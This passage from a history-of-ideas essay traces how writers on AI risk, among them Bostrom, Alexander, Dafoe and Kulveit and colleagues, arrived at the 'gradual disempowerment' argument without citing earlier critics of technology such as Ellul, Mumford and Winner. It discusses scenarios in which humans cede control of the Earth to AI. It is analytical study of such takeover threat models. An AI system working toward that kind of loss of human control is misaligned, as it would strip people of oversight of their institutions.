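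A small calculation shows how much an absence can tell us. Let r be the chance that an author has read Winner, and c the chance that someone who has read him would cite him. If the author doesn't cite him, the chance that they have read him anyway is

r(1 − c)/(1 − rc)

If r is 50% and c is 30%, the missing citation lowers the probability only slightly, from 50% to about 41%. If c is 90%, the probability falls to about 9%. The lower value of c is more realistic here, because only three of the works that Kulveit and colleagues cite appeared before 1980.

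The writers' own statements would be better evidence, but there are few. Alexander mentions his "very little knowledge of Marx" while guessing that Marx had understood the problem well. Christiano wrote in 2019 that his concerns weren't new, but his essay has no list of references. Kulveit and colleagues say they are generalising earlier work on how AI affects single systems, such as the economy or culture. Nothing in their paper suggests that they considered and rejected the older critics.

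### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom later came much closer to the older literature. He wrote *The Future of Humanity* (2009) for a collection on the philosophy of technology, and in it he defined technology almost as broadly as Ellul defined technique. His definition includes double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings.

In the same essay he proposed the technological completion conjecture, which is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasoned that neglecting a line of research only delays it, because instruments and general knowledge keep improving until even a tiny effort is enough. For example, if a country closed its only laboratory for growing artificial organs, two students might be able to grow them with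 ordinary equipment sixty years later.

This sounds like Ellul's law that people will do whatever they can do, but it is much more careful. Ellul said that people would use each technique as soon as they had it, whereas Bostrom wrote only about gaining capabilities and added that people might never use them. Austria's decision not to start its finished nuclear plant therefore counts against Ellul's law but not against Bostrom's claim.

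However, the conjecture is very hard to test. Bostrom noted that it could be false if some possible technology is too difficult ever to develop, or if people never develop one that they could have. But the conjecture has no deadline, so a defender can always say that people will develop a missing technology later.

Bostrom wrote that one can think technology sets the ground rules of civilisation without accepting a strong form of technological determinism. He allowed that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might not happen. He repeated the technological completion conjecture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The summary in *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is less careful. It omits Bostrom's words "important basic", which makes the claim cover every capability that physics allows.

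The conjecture supports only part of the argument for gradual disempowerment. If it is true, AI that can do nearly all human work will probably exist one day. But the conjecture doesn't imply that people would then hand their institutions over to AI, and Bostrom thought such outcomes depended on laws, culture, choices and chance.

### Meditations on Moloch

Alexander published his essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in July 2014. He took its central image from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (1956), in which Moloch, an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, stands for a civilisation that devours its own people. Alexander used the name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. According to one copy of the essay, he had been reading Ginsberg, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the British philosopher Nick Land that month. He seems to have reached the rest of the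 essay's ideas without Ellul, whose book had come out in France two years before "Howl".

To show how a society could be miserable with no one in charge, he imagined a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who refuses or objects. Every citizen hates the rules but obeys for fear of the others. Changing the leader would not help, because the leader is just as afraid. Winner had asked "What governs?" about societies like this, though his cases were less clear-cut.

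Most of Alexander's examples are real, such as arms races and the spread of farming. In each example, people compete for something, and one of them gets ahead by giving up something else they value. The others have to do the same or lose. In the end nobody is ahead, and everyone has lost what they gave up. Alexander thought four things had kept this from ruining everything: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and people's ability to coordinate. He expected advancing technology to overcome these restraints.

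Alexander's discussion of customers and workers contains much of the argument of 2025. He described a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that has to treat its workers well enough to keep them and make coffee good enough to sell. If somebody invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the owners no longer have a reason to care what happens to the workers. He wrote that as robots outdo more and more people, those people also stop mattering as customers, because they have no money.

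This passes the test of same cause and same effect better than anything in the older books. Kulveit and colleagues added a developed account of the state, which Alexander had thought "less obviously vulnerable", and an account of how trouble in one system spreads to the others.

Alexander wanted people to build a superintelligent AI, which he called a Gardener, that shared human values and was strong enough to end harmful competition everywhere. The idea would have horrified Mumford, who would have recognised the Gardener as a megamachine with a perfect king. The older critics feared central authority at least as much as drift, so someone who saw central control as the cure would have found little to use in Mumford's praise of craftsmen.

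### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The two literatures also share an ancestor in the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1948 he warned that automation could leave the average person with nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy. The next year he wrote to warn Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union, about automatic factories.

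In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener added that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers makes them parts of a machine, even though they are flesh and blood. He had described both the replacement of workers and something very like the megamachine sixteen years before Mumford's essay on the pyramids.

Writers on AI safety still quote Wiener, but they remember what he said about a machine's goals much better than what he said about factories and institutions. In 1960 he wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Stuart Russell repeats this warning in *Human Compatible* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues cite.

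Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, could have passed the older critics' ideas to AI researchers. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that people confided in it. Winner thanked him in the preface to *Autonomous Technology*. In his own book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum drew on Mumford and argued that computers had become indispensable largely because institutions had rebuilt themselves around them.

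John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review that began by linking it to the views of Mumford and Ellul. So at least one founder of AI research knew of these critics in 1976, and he used their names to dismiss a colleague. A student who trusted McCarthy would have had little reason to look them up.

### From Ellul to Bill Joy

The most notorious link is Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. He read Ellul's *The Technological Society* in the early 1970s and thought it matched what he already believed. The political theorist Sean Fleming later went through Kaczynski's papers and found that Ellul was a main source of his ideas about technology.

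In September 1995 The Washington Post printed Kaczynski's manifesto in the hope of ending the bombings. In three of its paragraphs, he imagines machines that can do everything better than people. In one version, people drift into depending on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control, and everyone else becomes superfluous because nobody needs their work.

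The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted these paragraphs in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a largely optimistic book about intelligent computers. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, read them there and was shaken to learn that they were by Kaczynski, one of whose bombs had badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy still thought the reasoning had some merit, and he reprinted the paragraphs in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000.

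Joy asked another friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis, about people merging with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy himself most feared something more sudden, that small groups could release engineered organisms or tiny machines that copy themselves.

Bostrom's 2002 paper cites both Joy's essay and Kurzweil's book, which completes a weak chain from Ellul to the academic study of existential risk. Bostrom mentioned Joy's essay for the controversy it had caused, and based his own scenario of slow catastrophe on evolution and economics. Kaczynski's manifesto also never named Ellul, so someone who met the argument in Joy's Wired essay would not have learned that part of it came from him.

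### Dafoe's move from STS to AI

Dafoe is the clearest case of someone who knew the older critics and went on to work on AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he began his doctorate at Cornell, in a leading STS department, because he wanted to explain the long trends in history. As he remembers it, people there told him that this was technological determinism, a straw man that nobody serious defended. He thinks scholars dismissed the large questions because their own methods suited small ones, and that this was a mistake.

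Dafoe went on to study great-power politics and later became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. An earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, lists a paper on policy for superintelligent machines that he wrote with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn. In 2019 he helped define structural AI risk.

Kulveit and colleagues could therefore take the mechanism of competition from Dafoe without going back to the critics he had started from. Old books often drop out of science this way. The sociologist Robert Merton called it obliteration by incorporation, in which later work absorbs an idea so fully that people stop citing its source. But Dafoe passed on mainly what he found useful, the question of why free choices produce a forced direction. His theory did not include Winner's idea that people's goals change to suit their machines, so readers did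 not get that idea from Dafoe.

### Which explanation fits best?

Education explains a lot of this rediscovery. Christiano and Critch trained in computer science and mathematics, Bostrom mainly in philosophy, and *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, most of whom work on AI. Many of these writers also published first on blogs and forums. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites nine blog posts, online essays or similar works, including one Twitter post. A referee for an STS journal would probably have asked why Winner wasn't cited, but forum posts don't have to pass peer review.

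If education matters, AI risk thinkers whose education differed from that of most of their peers should cite the critics more often. The few cases available mostly fit. Dafoe began in STS and discusses all three critics. Jedlička, who works at an institute of philosophy, cites Winner and complains that many accounts of AI risk still neglect STS and the history of technology. But the sample is very small, and Bostrom, a philosopher, doesn't fit the pattern well.

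Attitudes to technology may have mattered as much as what these thinkers had read. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of the study of existential risk, describes the field's first wave as transhumanist and techno-utopian. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome human limits. In 2002 Bostrom counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster in itself. People who thought this way would have seen Ellul as an opponent. But this explains less about 2025, since by then many writers on AI risk were asking governments to slow AI down.

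The turn against determinism in STS explains why scholars of technology did not bring the critics' question to AI, but not why nobody from outside found the books. They were in any large university library, and scholars still often cited *The Technological Society*. AI researchers would probably have learned of these ideas if they had read more history of technology, or if STS scholars had still been arguing about Ellul, since someone would then have sent those scholars a draft.

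The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety came too late to start the separation between safety research and STS, since the earlier critics of technology were already missing from Bostrom's references in 2002. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, drew more on STS than safety researchers did. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, saying that it dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored present harms. By then relations were bad enough that a safety researcher might well have avoided the work that ethicists drew on. But some people have tried to bring the two sides together, including Kasirzadeh, whose account of slow collapse builds on the everyday harms that ethicists study.

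Another explanation is that the old books offered no mechanism and no probabilities. Writers on AI risk like probabilities, and Ellul never gave any. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, and he placed most of that chance between 2030 and 2040. But Alexander built the best-known essay in this tradition around a poem, and Kulveit and colleagues cite McLuhan and give no probability of their own. The lack of a mechanism is a better explanation than the lack of probabilities, since Dafoe supplied a mechanism and Kulveit and colleagues cite him for it.

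Kaczynski probably did less to discredit these ideas than one might expect. STS scholars had turned against determinism about ten years before the public heard of his manifesto. Joy then quoted it at length in one of the most widely discussed technology essays of its time, which suggests that people could still discuss the argument. Some writers may have avoided Ellul because of Kaczynski, but few would say so, which makes the effect almost impossible to measure.

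The newer argument could be made before machines could replace human thought. Wiener saw in 1948 that people might have nothing left to sell, and Alexander wrote about his coffee plantation eight years before ChatGPT. Recent progress in AI surely explains why far more people took the argument seriously in 2025 than in 1977. But even if the argument had depended on that progress, this would only explain why the older critics left it unfinished, not why the people who finished it left those critics out.

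### Does finding an idea twice make it more likely?

One could argue that AI researchers who had never read Ellul confirmed his conclusions by reaching similar ones, because a claim is more likely to be true when people arrive at it independently.

Theorists of autonomous technology and AI risk thinkers were connected, at least indirectly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been independent. Wiener influenced both groups. Aldous Huxley recommended Ellul's book to the Americans who had it translated, and Bostrom's 2002 paper cites Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Almost everyone in both groups probably also grew up with stories like *Frankenstein*. Even without these connections, they could have made the same mistake, because people in large industrial societies often feel that nobody is in control, and might feel this whether or not it was true.

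The resemblance is also partly due to selection. Ellul made many claims, and a reader who knows the 2025 argument will notice the ones that fit it. Someone looking for support for central planning could have found that in his work too.

The agreement about competition is more impressive. Bostrom reached it through evolution, while Dafoe reached it through the history of technology and states. Both concluded that people who give up something valuable to get ahead can force others to do the same. Alexander agreed, but he had been reading Bostrom, so his agreement adds little. This convergence is modest evidence that the mechanism is real. It does little to support Ellul, who never worked out the mechanism, and it can't show how strong the mechanism is. Two centuries of data on how quickly countries adopted new technology are better evidence of its strength.

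### What starting again cost

Writers who start from scratch can repeat old mistakes. Alexander suggested that an absolute monarch escapes competitive pressures because he stands outside every competition, although he also warned that this risks producing a Stalin. Readers quickly replied that a monarch needs the support of his generals and officials. Mumford had already made the same point about the Pharaohs, whose machine fell apart when people stopped obeying.

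*Gradual Disempowerment* has more serious omissions. It leaves out Winner's work on reverse adaptation, in which a system can satisfy people by changing what they want. It also leaves out the evidence that Ellul was wrong to claim people can't correct technology at its source. Including this would have been just as useful, because it gives good reason to ask how people might fight back against AI.

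But starting fresh also spared the newer writers some trouble. They didn't have to settle whether Ellul was a determinist before asking whether a government funded by AI revenue would still listen to its citizens. They also avoided his habit of treating technique as one indivisible thing, which made it hard for him to say which part anyone should change. Kulveit and colleagues' argument has separate parts that somebody could check, so they can suggest counting how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

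They also reached readers whom the critics seldom had. McCarthy could dismiss Weizenbaum as a moralist, but AI companies find it harder to dismiss their own employees. Dafoe joined DeepMind in 2021 because he thought he could give better advice from inside. Mumford might have called the job a bribe. Dafoe's own explanation was that at the great turning points of history, much depends on the ideas and character of a few people in the room. This is surprising, because his best-known theory is that competition forces everyone to take the same path.
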